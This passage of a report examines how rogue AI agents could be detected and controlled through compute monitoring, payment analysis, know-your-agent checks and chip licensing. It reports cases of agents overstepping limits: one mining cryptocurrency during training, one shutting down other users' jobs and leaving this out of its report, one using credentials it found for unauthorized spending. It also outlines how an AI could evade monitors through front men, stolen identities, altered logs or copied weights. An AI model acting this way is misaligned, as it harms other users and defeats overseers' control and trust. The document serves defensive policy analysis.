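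The evidence about motive is weaker still. In The Block's interpretation, the agent apparently decided that more computing and money would help it finish its tasks. This would fit a long-standing prediction in AI safety that systems with very different goals will tend to acquire resources, because resources are useful for almost any goal. Wang and colleagues call the behavior an "instrumental" side effect of training, which may refer to the same idea, but they offer no evidence that the agent had a plan for the money. The agent may simply have learned to try many commands, some of them harmful.

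### An alarm built for other threats

The firewall could flag the traffic without any information about whether an employee, a criminal or an AI was behind it, or what they wanted the coins for. That is the main attraction of a defense that doesn't depend on the route of attack, and in this case it worked before anyone on the team suspected the agent.

ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) argues that even well-resourced teams are poorly prepared for agents that overstep their boundaries, since a firewall caught the problem before any monitoring of the agent's behavior did. That criticism is fair, because the team had the agent's logs all along but examined the relevant ones only after repeated alerts.

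The mining was also easy for the firewall to detect. Mining is a familiar crime with recognizable traffic, and there is almost no innocent reason for it on a server used only to train AI. If the agent had used the same chips to run its own experiments, the work would have looked much like training and might not have produced any outside traffic.

*ClashBench* (2026), a test of what agents do when their task conflicts with someone else's work, includes a case of misuse that a firewall would miss. Researchers asked an agent running an open Qwen model to complete a job on a machine with a single Nvidia H200 chip. Two other users' training jobs already occupied much of the chip's memory. The agent first described them as "stale" leftovers, then identified them as training jobs and shut them both down. Its own job passed every check, and its final report didn't mention the other users or what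 it had done to their work. The agent didn't need to send any suspicious traffic out of the building, and a chart of the chip's workload might have shown only one busy period after another. The two users whose training jobs were shut down would be the most likely to notice.

Nothing in the Alibaba team's account suggests that the agent tried to hide. It sent recognizable mining traffic through a monitored network and left its commands in logs that the researchers could read. An agent that disguised its traffic or altered the logs would be much harder to catch, and this case provides no evidence of how well a firewall would work against one.

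The agent also ran on Alibaba's own machines, so the company had both the firewall's alerts and the training records. The investigation succeeded because the researchers could compare them. On rented servers, different companies would have held the two sets of records, and with an escaped AI there might be no training records to compare.

Speed was the weakest part of the response. The alarm promptly led to an urgent meeting, but the team took at least several training runs to identify the cause. A model of ROME's size takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an outgoing connection of one gigabit per second could transfer that in eight minutes. The team doesn't report any attempt to copy the weights, and it has since published them. But for a company with a secret and more dangerous model, a delay of several runs could be far too long.

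### The proposal to watch for internal misuse

Some researchers had already argued that AI companies need alarms for this purpose. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) recommended four safeguards in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. One was for developers to have robust tools to detect their own AI agents "egregiously misusing compute", for example by starting unauthorized training runs or doing research on weapons of mass destruction.

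Clymer and colleagues made the recommendation because they expected companies to hand over much of their research to agents. An agent that runs experiments needs access to many chips, and as agents take over more of the work, people will check less of it. They worried that an agent could use chips meant for experiments to study how to defeat the systems that monitor it, contaminate the data for future models, or copy itself to other machines. It could also tamper with the servers so that developers no longer knew what code was running on them. They compared this to Stuxnet, malware that hid its code from the Iranian scientists whose equipment it attacked.

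Their deadline for having the tools is the point at which agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. They define this as the point at which giving up its agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The Alibaba case suggests that this deadline is too late for the simpler tools, since it happened while the team was still teaching a fairly small model to do ordinary software tasks.

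A basic version of such a tool could compare what each chip is doing with the job the company assigned to it. If a company has 10,000 chips and their combined workload normally varies by 2%, an agent could divert 50 of them without making the total look unusual. Checking each chip could find all 50. But an agent with permission to start experiments could give its own project an innocent name, so the company would also have to examine what the code does. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest combining monitoring with limits on how much compute an experiment may use. They want these measures to withstand a model that is trying to defeat them, unless the company has strong evidence that it can trust the model. They also want a plan for restricting an agent's access after suspicious activity and shutting it down if necessary.

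By October 2026, at least one research group was running a monitor of this kind. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which agents do AI research on a fixed budget while a separate agent monitors their actions and spending in real time. In one run, a research agent using Anthropic's Opus 5 found login credentials that the researchers had left within its reach for another purpose. It used them to send requests to about 14 models, checking its balance before and after each request, and the balance didn't change. The monitor reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after the agent had made 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06.

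Spending that small would hardly show up in a company's accounts, and it was far smaller than the large-scale misuse Clymer and colleagues had in mind. The monitor could catch it because it had access to the agent's actions as well as its bills, and because the experiment had clear rules about which models the agent could use. This one success suggests that a developer watching its own agents can act much earlier than the Alibaba team did, but it doesn't show how many violations the monitor would miss, especially if the research agent knew about the monitor and tried to avoid detection.

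## Telling rogue buying and earning from ordinary automated business

A bank or cloud company whose customer is somebody else's software has much less evidence to work with than the RSIGym monitor had. It sees orders and payments, and many of its lawful customers are programs too.

### Lawful customers that are software

Trading programs have placed orders for decades without a person approving each one. Online stores use autoscaling, software that rents extra cloud machines when traffic rises and gives them up when it falls. If a product suddenly becomes popular while a store's staff are asleep, the store might go from ten machines to several hundred. To the cloud company, this could look a lot like an AI making copies of itself.

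Some AI agents now hold money as well. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes software kits that let an agent manage its own cryptocurrency wallet. One agent, Terminal of Truths, received a wallet containing a joke currency and promoted the currency until its holding was worth over $1 million. Two other agents made payments that might have looked like the work of a rogue AI to anyone who saw only the transactions. Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but mistakenly sent tokens worth $450,000, and an attacker stole $100,000 from AIxbt by planting commands that led it to send the money.

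Many agent purchases use x402, a payment system that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025. When an agent asks a website for data, the site replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment and receives the data. The agent needs no account with the seller and no human approval. A company called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain (a public ledger) and pays the transaction fee.

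The research company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million of these payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, according to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*. Over 87% were for ten cents or less. Agents bought computing power, web data, programming tools and the services of other AI models, as wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reports.

Little money has moved through x402, and much of it may have nothing to do with agents. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. About half remained after Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remainder, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like it came from agents. Hodge counted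 only payers whose amounts varied, so the estimate may leave out simple agents that buy one service repeatedly.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, reached a similar conclusion by tracing the money. They examined 136.7 million payments made on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million in total. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 64% stayed among wallets with a common source of funds or suspiciously similar addresses. Only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. Because facilitators cover the fees, somebody who wants x402 to look popular can make millions of payments to themselves almost for free.

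A third count, Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month*, gives a total for August 2026 alone that is about fifty times Hodge's total for the whole period. Bitquery counted every payment with the same technical form, and almost all of the money went through one bridge, a service that moves funds between blockchains.

All these payments are public, but specialists still disagree on how many came from agents. Hodge explains that a scheduled script and an AI agent leave identical records. Identifying the agents that nobody controls would be even harder.

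### Four signals and their innocent explanations

The most obvious sign of a rogue agent would be that nobody takes responsibility for it, but this is weak evidence when the agent uses a cryptocurrency wallet, which doesn't need a name attached. Public registries let people declare that an agent is theirs, but Hodge reports that most don't and that nobody verifies the claims. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, cites research showing that many entries in one such registry are placeholders with no active agent behind them. A missing owner is stronger evidence at a bank, which has to know who its customers are.

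Spending that only buys more compute would fit METR's scenario, in which hidden agents use their income to run more copies. It would also fit many ordinary agents, since the use of AI models is the largest category of x402 purchases, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). A young AI company may also spend nearly everything on chips. A better signal might be an account that earns money from strangers and never pays any of it to a person, since most companies pay staff and most agents spend a budget from their owner. But a hobbyist's agent that reinvests its earnings would look the same, and a rogue AI could hire someone to avoid standing out.

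Groups of new, linked accounts are a classic sign of fraud, but they are becoming normal for agents. BTC-ECHO reports that the median time between funding a wallet and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, which Chainalysis takes as a sign that people now set up wallets for particular tasks. Ling and colleagues point out that companies managing wallets for their customers' agents often fund them all from one central account. A ring of fake buyers also has one funder and many payers.

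Money launderers use layered transfers, which are payments through a chain of accounts, to hide where money came from. An ordinary agent purchase can also involve several transfers. A company fills the agent's wallet from its main account, a facilitator submits the payment, and the seller later moves its receipts elsewhere. These intermediaries also handle a lot of unrelated money. When Ling and colleagues added up every USDC transfer sent by addresses that had ever submitted a payment of this type, they got $42 billion rather than $44 million.

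Ling and colleagues found one test that still works when the honest customers are bots. It checks whether the money ends up outside the payer's control. This exposes fake commerce, where the money comes back to the payer, but it wouldn't expose a rogue AI that rents chips, because the AI's money goes to a real seller.

Banks' existing alarms for large payments may not go off at all. Hodge notes that agent payments fall below nearly every threshold for size but exceed nearly every threshold for number. An alarm for payments over $10,000 would miss a million payments of one cent, and an alarm for a thousand payments a day would go off for any busy agent.

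### Searching from outside

Researchers without access to bank or company records must rely on public information. *Signals in the Noise*, the June 2026 paper whose scenario of an escaping agent appeared earlier, examines how much that information could reveal. It reports interviews with 14 experts and lists 12 traces that an uncontrolled AI might leave.

They considered two threat models. The "power-seeking agent" escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and other resources. In "institutional compromise", an organization gives an AI wide authority, and the AI gradually goes beyond what anyone intended. Their example is a defense ministry's supply system that reroutes shipments and makes purchases on its own judgment while giving plausible explanations. That AI spends the ministry's money through authorized accounts, so payment monitoring would probably miss it. They suggest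 checking public records for signs such as contracts increasingly going to a few suppliers, although a ministry might also concentrate its contracts to get a discount.

The suggested indicators for the power-seeking agent include cryptocurrency activity that doesn't match human patterns. This indicator is less useful now that lawful software has made more than a hundred million such payments. The researchers give a low rating to a similar indicator, activity at a nonhuman pace, because it is easy to mimic.

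The researchers have more confidence in watching internet traffic to the companies that run the most capable models. One expert called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", because an agent that uses such a model must contact its provider for every step of reasoning. Lawful users also contact these providers, however, and the researchers concede that only unusual volume or timing would stand out. The method also assumes that the agent relies on a model run by a provider. An AI that had copied its own weights onto stolen or purchased chips would not need to contact one.

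Renting would be cheap enough to escape notice. The researchers estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day at a cost of about $75, or roughly $2,250 a month. An ordinary software team could easily have a bill that size.

Public transcripts are the best-tested source. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that users had shared online between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as systems deceiving users or getting around safeguards. This method works when a user notices something strange and posts it. Few people would have the chance to do that with an escaped agent that deals mostly with cloud companies and other software.

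The experts disagreed about whether outside detection could work. One said that people had spent years trying to flag abnormal behavior automatically but "we never really succeeded at that", and that hand-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. But nobody has such a description of a rogue AI's finances. Another expert thought it futile to tell agents from people by their technical traces, and recommended looking for harmful results, whether a person or an AI caused them.

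The researchers call their methods exploratory and say that they had no confirmed incident to test them on. They leave the financial traces of agents to future research, partly because an agent might steal computing power instead of paying for it. They conclude that public information isn't enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Access to the records of cloud companies and AI providers would help considerably. For example, they rate the chance of spotting an AI's unexpected copies as low for outsiders but high for someone with a regulator's access.

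### Why a good detector would mostly flag innocent accounts

Better data would still leave a problem of numbers. The following example is invented, and nobody knows the real figures.

Suppose 10 million accounts belong to automated customers and 100 of these are rogue. A detector catches 90% of the rogue accounts, and its false positive rate, the share of innocent accounts it wrongly flags, is 0.1%. It flags 90 rogue accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are right. For half of its alerts to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or fewer than one innocent account in 100,000.

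| Invented case | Rogue accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rogue accounts, 0.1% false positives | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The same, with 0.0009% false positives | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.1%, plus an independent second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.1%, plus a second check that shares half its mistakes with the first | 81 | 5,050 | 1.6% |
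| 10,000 rogue accounts, 0.1% false positives | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |

The first detector would still be useful to investigators. About one in 112 flagged accounts would be rogue, compared with one in 100,000 accounts overall. If reviewing an account takes two hours, ten people could review all the alerts in a year. They would need to be much faster if the agents could finish an attack in a week. But a bank that automatically froze every flagged account would cut off about 110 innocent customers for each rogue one.

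A second check can help a lot, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Of the accounts that fail the first check, the second check in the table flags 90% of the rogue ones and 1% of the innocent ones. But a company that manages wallets for thousands of agents might trigger the alarms for linked accounts, missing owners and layered transfers just because of how it does business. If half of the innocent accounts that fail the first check also fail the second, the second check hardly improves the odds that a flagged account is rogue.

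In the last row of the table, the same detector is much more reliable because there are 100 times as many rogue accounts, but a defender would like to catch the agents before they multiply.

The 90% figure is also generous, since nobody has a set of known rogue accounts to measure it on. One expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* said company security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because they don't need to know that to stop it.

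### The record of anti-money-laundering monitoring

Banks have searched for rare criminals among ordinary customers for decades. Their software flags unusual transactions, employees review the alerts, and the banks report the suspicious ones to the government. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 financial institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of about 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held at all 19, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The institutions spent about $2.4 billion a year on this and related compliance work.

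Authorities recover very little criminal money. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that EU countries froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and permanently confiscated 1.1%. Ronald Pol, a researcher and critic of the system, puts the worldwide figure at around 0.1% in *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020). Pol also estimates that complying with anti-money-laundering rules costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

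These figures are open to dispute. Criminals hide their income, so the total that the authorities failed to recover is partly guesswork. Banks have an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful. Counting follow-up inquiries also misses investigators who search the government's database of reports without contacting the bank. A 2020 GAO study found that more than 70% of surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used such reports in their investigations. Recovery rates also leave out any crimes that the rules deterred. There seems to be fairly good evidence that the reports help with particular cases, but much less that the system takes a significant share of criminals' income.

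Recovering 1% of a rogue AI's income would barely slow its growth. In the earlier example, hidden agents earned 20% more than their chips cost, so their population grew by 20% a month. Seizing 1% of their income would reduce this to just under 19%. But growth would stop if banks' checks forced the agents to pay a launderer a sixth of their income. Monitoring might therefore do more by making money expensive to move than by finding it.

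### Asking agents to identify themselves

"Know your agent" proposals take another approach. Instead of looking for rogue agents in an anonymous crowd, a bank or seller would ask every agent to show who is responsible for it. Gong divides this into five checks:

- Identity: who operates the agent, and which person or company is legally behind it.
- Capability: which model and tools it uses, and what it can do.
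- Authority: what its owner allows it to do, including which accounts it may use and how much it may spend.
- Provenance: the records that connect a particular action to an instruction, a model version and the data it relied on.
- Recourse: who can pause the agent, withdraw its permissions or settle a dispute.

Suppose a delivery company's agent tries to rent 50 AI chips. The cloud company confirms that the delivery company exists and that its agent can place such orders. It then finds that the agent has permission to spend $200 a day on maps and weather data, and that no instruction mentions chips, so it refuses the order and calls the person listed as responsible. Gong stresses the difference between capability and authority, because an agent may be able to do many things its owner never approved. Gong would let agents make small purchases from approved suppliers automatically, but require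 a person's attention for new suppliers, unusual amounts or changes to the agent's permissions.

Provenance is the hardest of the five to check. Payment receipts and activity logs exist, but Gong notes that no common standard exists for combining them into evidence a stranger could verify. Somebody also has to protect the logs from the agent.

The lack of a registered owner would be useful evidence that an account is rogue only if almost every lawful agent took part. If just 1% of the 10 million innocent accounts in the earlier example stayed out, 100,000 innocent accounts would be unregistered alongside the 100 rogue ones, so only about one unregistered account in 1,000 would be rogue. Sellers could refuse all unregistered accounts, but they would turn away many honest customers.

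### Stolen identities and human front men

A rogue agent could steal a registered agent's credentials, which would let it pass the identity check and use the real agent's permissions. Spending limits would reduce the damage. At the rental prices in Air and colleagues' study, one H100 chip costs $60 to $96 a day, so an agent with a $50 daily limit couldn't keep even one running. But a rogue AI that stole a hundred such identities could rent between 52 and 83 chips. The owners might notice the missing money within days, and they would then need a quick way to cancel the stolen credentials.

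An AI could also find a front man to register it. He would give his real name, open a real company and claim to have approved every purchase. All five checks could still pass, because they show that somebody accepts responsibility but can't easily show who is making the decisions. The front man might not even know that he works for an AI. Marino and Juels point out that a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can guarantee payment for work without either side having to trust the other. This would make it easier to recruit people who never learn who hired them.

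Needing a front man still makes things harder for the AI. He wants payment, he can go to prison, and the police can question him, whereas an anonymous wallet gives them no one to question. If he registered forty other agents, his name would also link them. A rogue AI could avoid that link by using a different person for each account, but it would then have many more people to pay and keep quiet.

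### How much cryptocurrency lets an agent avoid

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency removes the controls that banks provide. No bank has to approve a transfer, and a harmful smart contract can keep running even after everyone has identified it. Governments can still check identities where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, but Marino and Juels list several ways around these checks, such as exchanges in countries with weak rules and "mixers", which combine many users' money to hide its source.

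Today's agent payments are easier to control than this suggests. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value sent through x402 was in USDC, which its issuer, Circle, can freeze. Nearly every listed seller asks for USDC, so an agent that lost access to it would have trouble buying from most of the sellers that now serve agents, much as the spam sellers struggled without card payments. Ling and colleagues also identified only 30 facilitators on Base, one of which dominated.

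This may not last. A seller could accept another currency with little effort, and anyone can become a facilitator. An agent could also pay for chips with bitcoin or launder its money into an ordinary bank account. Freezing wallets doesn't solve the detection problem either, because Circle can freeze a wallet only after somebody has identified it.

### The cost to everyone else's privacy

Know-your-agent checks might require an agent to prove that a purchase was legitimate by keeping a record of the instruction behind it, the data it used and the tools it called. For an agent that books medical appointments or looks for a divorce lawyer, these records would reveal more than a card statement does. Gong suggests keeping these records private but available to auditors and regulators where the law requires it. Cryptographic methods could eventually prove that an agent followed its rules without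 revealing the details, but Gong considers them a specialized technique for now.

Identity checks create a privacy risk on public blockchains, because anyone who learns which wallet belongs to a person can look up that wallet's past payments. A company that holds a list of agents' owners would therefore have to guard it carefully. A thief who copied the list could work out what each owner's agent had bought, including purchases made before the checks began.

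## Controlling chips and rented computing

A rogue agent can open a new wallet in minutes, but it can't make its own chips. Barnett and colleagues compared five plans for halting dangerous AI and found that all five required substantial control over compute, by tracking chips, monitoring datacenters or restricting factories.

### Few factories and large buyers

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Barnett and colleagues estimate that there are dozens of highly advanced chip factories. These factories are so large, expensive and fragile that governments could easily check whether their rivals had stopped production, for example with satellite images and electricity readings.

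Chip buyers are large too. Licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) show that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers by May 2026, about a quarter of them for Tencent and Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and the records cover only one country's orders, but they suggest that a regulator could track many chips by monitoring a few buyers.

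Most AI computing power is also in relatively few large datacenters, which use enough electricity to be conspicuous. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full power, before cooling, about as much as 6,000 American homes. But the 13 H100s that could hold one of the top open models draw about 9 kilowatts, less than some home car chargers. Power use can therefore expose a site that trains large models, but probably not a small one that only runs them.

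Chip design is becoming less concentrated. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan analyst's estimate that Nvidia accounts for 39% of top AI developers' agreements for future computing, down from over 80% in 2023–2025, as developers turn to their own chips and to rival suppliers. The estimate covers future deals rather than chips in use, but it means that a control that only Nvidia builds into its chips will reach less of the market each year, unless other designers adopt it or governments impose it at the factories.

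### Checking who rents the chips

A know-your-customer rule would require cloud companies to verify a customer's name and find out who owns the business when an account is opened. The companies would then watch for use that doesn't match the stated purpose, and refuse service or alert the government if they found a problem.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The rule appears never to have taken effect.

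Companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, got access to about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips through servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth about $100 million. An Indonesian company bought the chips only after it found INF Tech as a customer.

The Commerce Department responded with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, says the rule should stop foreign companies from getting around chip restrictions through datacenters in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a datacenter that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing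 performance". Those companies are ones with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

Suppliers must also ask whether a datacenter's customers belong to the restricted group. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, and that companies already renting out more than the limit have 90 days to get a license. This resembles the pressure card networks put on the spam sellers' banks, since the many cloud companies all need chips from a few suppliers. Nvidia has started to use this power itself, refusing to sell to customers who rent more than half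 their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*.

The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to expand its authority. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives by 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

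Even if the rule survives, it would barely affect a rogue AI, because the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered. An agent that rented chips through a shell company in Ohio would not trigger it. Even an agent posing as a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s, enough for more than 50 installations of a top open model.

Identity checks would do more if they covered every large cloud customer, wherever it was based. A rogue AI would then need a front man or a stolen identity to rent chips. But the checks wouldn't stop an AI that took over the machines of a customer who had already passed them. In that case, only the cloud company's monitoring or an unexpectedly high bill might expose the AI. If the AI bought its own chips, no cloud company would be involved, so the seller would have to do the checking.

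### Chips that report where they are

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key in its hardware and sends back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was somewhere in the region and not in Beijing, unless a smuggler had extracted the key and was using it on another machine.

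The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China, would allow this method but not require it. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, in a version that doesn't require companies to build location tracking or remote shutoff into chips. Inspections or written assurances from the company could be enough to comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

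The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this version mentions "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrived. This weakness is clear even without legal expertise, which Rehman does not claim to have.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill includes the act. As of December 1, 2026, Congress was still negotiating the final text.

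The chip industry disagrees about whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine.

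Nvidia already had a simpler version. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) describes software that tracks the chips in a customer's datacenters. Customers choose whether to use it, and it can't disable a chip, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. A smuggler would leave it off. Lau and colleagues report that by late November 2026, Nvidia had announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to verify where its chips were. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking in hardware their lowest grade for readiness, meaning it had no working prototype.

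Location reports show whether a chip is in the right building, but not what it is running. They could expose someone who carried stolen chips to another country. They wouldn't reveal an agent that rented chips or took them over remotely, because those chips would never move. They also wouldn't flag chips that the agent's human helpers bought legally and installed at the declared address.

The reports would be more useful after somebody had found a rogue AI. Investigators might trace an agent to an internet address but still need to find the machine. They could use a register of chip locations to work out which building to search, or which chips nearby were missing from the register. That could matter a lot if the agent was copying itself every hour.

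### Chips that need a renewed license

Location checks need somebody to act on what they find, while a licensed chip would stop by itself when its license ran out. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposed building this kind of control into AI chips. A government or international regulator could issue licenses for limited periods and shut off chips by refusing to renew their licenses.

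Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe how this could work as part of a worldwide "pause button" for AI training:

1. An authority decides how many operations a chip may perform before it needs permission again.
2. The chip counts its operations as it works.
3. When it reaches the limit, it shuts down or slows severely.
4. The owner asks for a new license, which the authority can refuse if, for example, the chip has moved to a prohibited country.
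5. The chip checks the authority's digital signature on the new license and starts working again.

The owner could deliver the license on a physical device, so the system would work even for a chip with no internet connection. Intel already uses a similar method to let customers activate processor features after purchase, but for sales rather than safety. No government requires AI chips to have an operating license.

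How well licensing works depends heavily on what the license counts. If a license allows 10²¹ operations, an H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ a second, would need a new one after less than 12 days at full speed. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that some regulations use, would take 10,000 such licenses, and the authority would almost certainly notice the requests.

Running an agent takes far less computation. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. *Signals in the Noise* estimated that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens a day, or about 10¹⁸ operations. A license of this size would last that agent 1,000 days. To stop a rogue agent, the license therefore has to expire after a set time, even if the chip has done little computation.

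With a 30-day license, a chip would run for an average of 15 more days after the authority decided to stop renewing it. A one-day license would reduce this to half a day. But if 10 million chips needed daily renewal, a failure at the authority could shut down nearly all of them within a day, including chips in hospitals and chips that defenders were using to fight the AI.

Licensing would be most useful against chips that a rogue AI had bought secretly. METR expected hidden clusters of chips to be impractical to find, but the authority wouldn't have to find them if every owner had to prove its identity before each renewal. The hidden chips would stop working when their licenses ran out. Rented and hijacked chips would be harder to stop because their owners, such as a cloud company or a university that didn't know an agent was using its server, would keep renewing the licenses. The authority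 would first have to learn which chips' licenses to refuse, and refusal would also cut off the innocent owner.

The signing key would be an obvious target, because an AI that stole it could issue itself as many licenses as it liked. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn about forged licenses and say a well-funded attacker might be able to tamper with a version that relies on firmware, the basic software inside a chip. NVIDIA argued in August 2025 that kill switches and built-in backdoors "create single points of failure". The company has a commercial interest in opposing them, but the objection is sound. Splitting the key among several organizations would make it harder to steal, but each renewal would then depend on more organizations being operational.

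A kill switch could avoid the need to constantly renew chips' licenses. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a device that slows or disables a chip when it receives a 64-byte message from a trusted outside monitor. The chips would keep working if the monitor failed. But an attacker might protect a chip by blocking the message, whereas blocking a license renewal would eventually turn the chip off.

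### Training a model and running one

The pause button is meant mainly to stop companies from training dangerous models, so many of its parts would come too late for an AI that had already escaped. The table lists the research time that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite for each control and the control's likely effect on an escaped AI.

| Control | Effect on training a large model | Effect on running an escaped one | Research still needed |
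|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof cap on a chip's operations | Stops the run, unless someone splits it into smaller runs | Little, unless the cap is very low | Several years |
| License with a fixed number of operations | Stops the run when renewals stop | Little, unless the license also expires with time | Within a year, using firmware |
| Limit on how many chips can work together | Prevents large clusters | None, if the model fits on the permitted number | Less than a year |
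| Encrypted weights that need an authorized chip | None | Stops copies from running elsewhere | 1 to 5 years |

Encrypted weights would therefore be the most useful of these controls against an AI that copied itself to another company's machines. They wouldn't stop it from misusing its own developer's chips or help with open models, because anyone can download those models' weights.

Barnett and colleagues treat post-training as a separate problem. Post-training is further training, such as practice at breaking into computers, that changes what a finished model does. It usually takes much less compute than the original training, so a limit designed for large training runs might not cover it. A rogue AI with a few dozen chips might be able to improve itself this way even if it could never train a new model from scratch.

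### Nvidia's Sentry

In autumn 2026, Nvidia announced Sentry, which monitors agents from outside the machine they are using. NVIDIA (2026) says that Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic and sits on the agent's only path to its model. Sentry compares the agent's requests with the operator's rules, inspects the server's memory for signs of changes, and can cut the agent off within milliseconds. In principle, an agent that took over the server's main software still could not change the rules or erase the record.

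This solves the speed problem that weakened Alibaba's response to its cryptocurrency-mining agent. Because Sentry can check whether a program is on the operator's approved list, it might also catch an outside agent that broke into a protected server. However, these are Nvidia's own claims, and a fast response helps only if the rules cover what the agent does.

Sentry wouldn't help with chips that a rogue AI controlled from the start. It isn't part of the AI chip, and the operator decides what it blocks (Schilling, 2026, *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*). A front man who bought servers for the AI could leave Sentry out or write rules that allowed everything. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry as a safety net rather than a universal off switch.

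### Ways around the chokepoint

Chip controls work only if dangerous AI needs hardware that ordinary people don't have, and this is becoming less true. ROME, the agent caught mining cryptocurrency, has about 30 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, as is common, they would take up 15 gigabytes and fit on a high-end gaming card. A model of that size can't do everything the best models can, but rules on datacenter chips wouldn't affect it.

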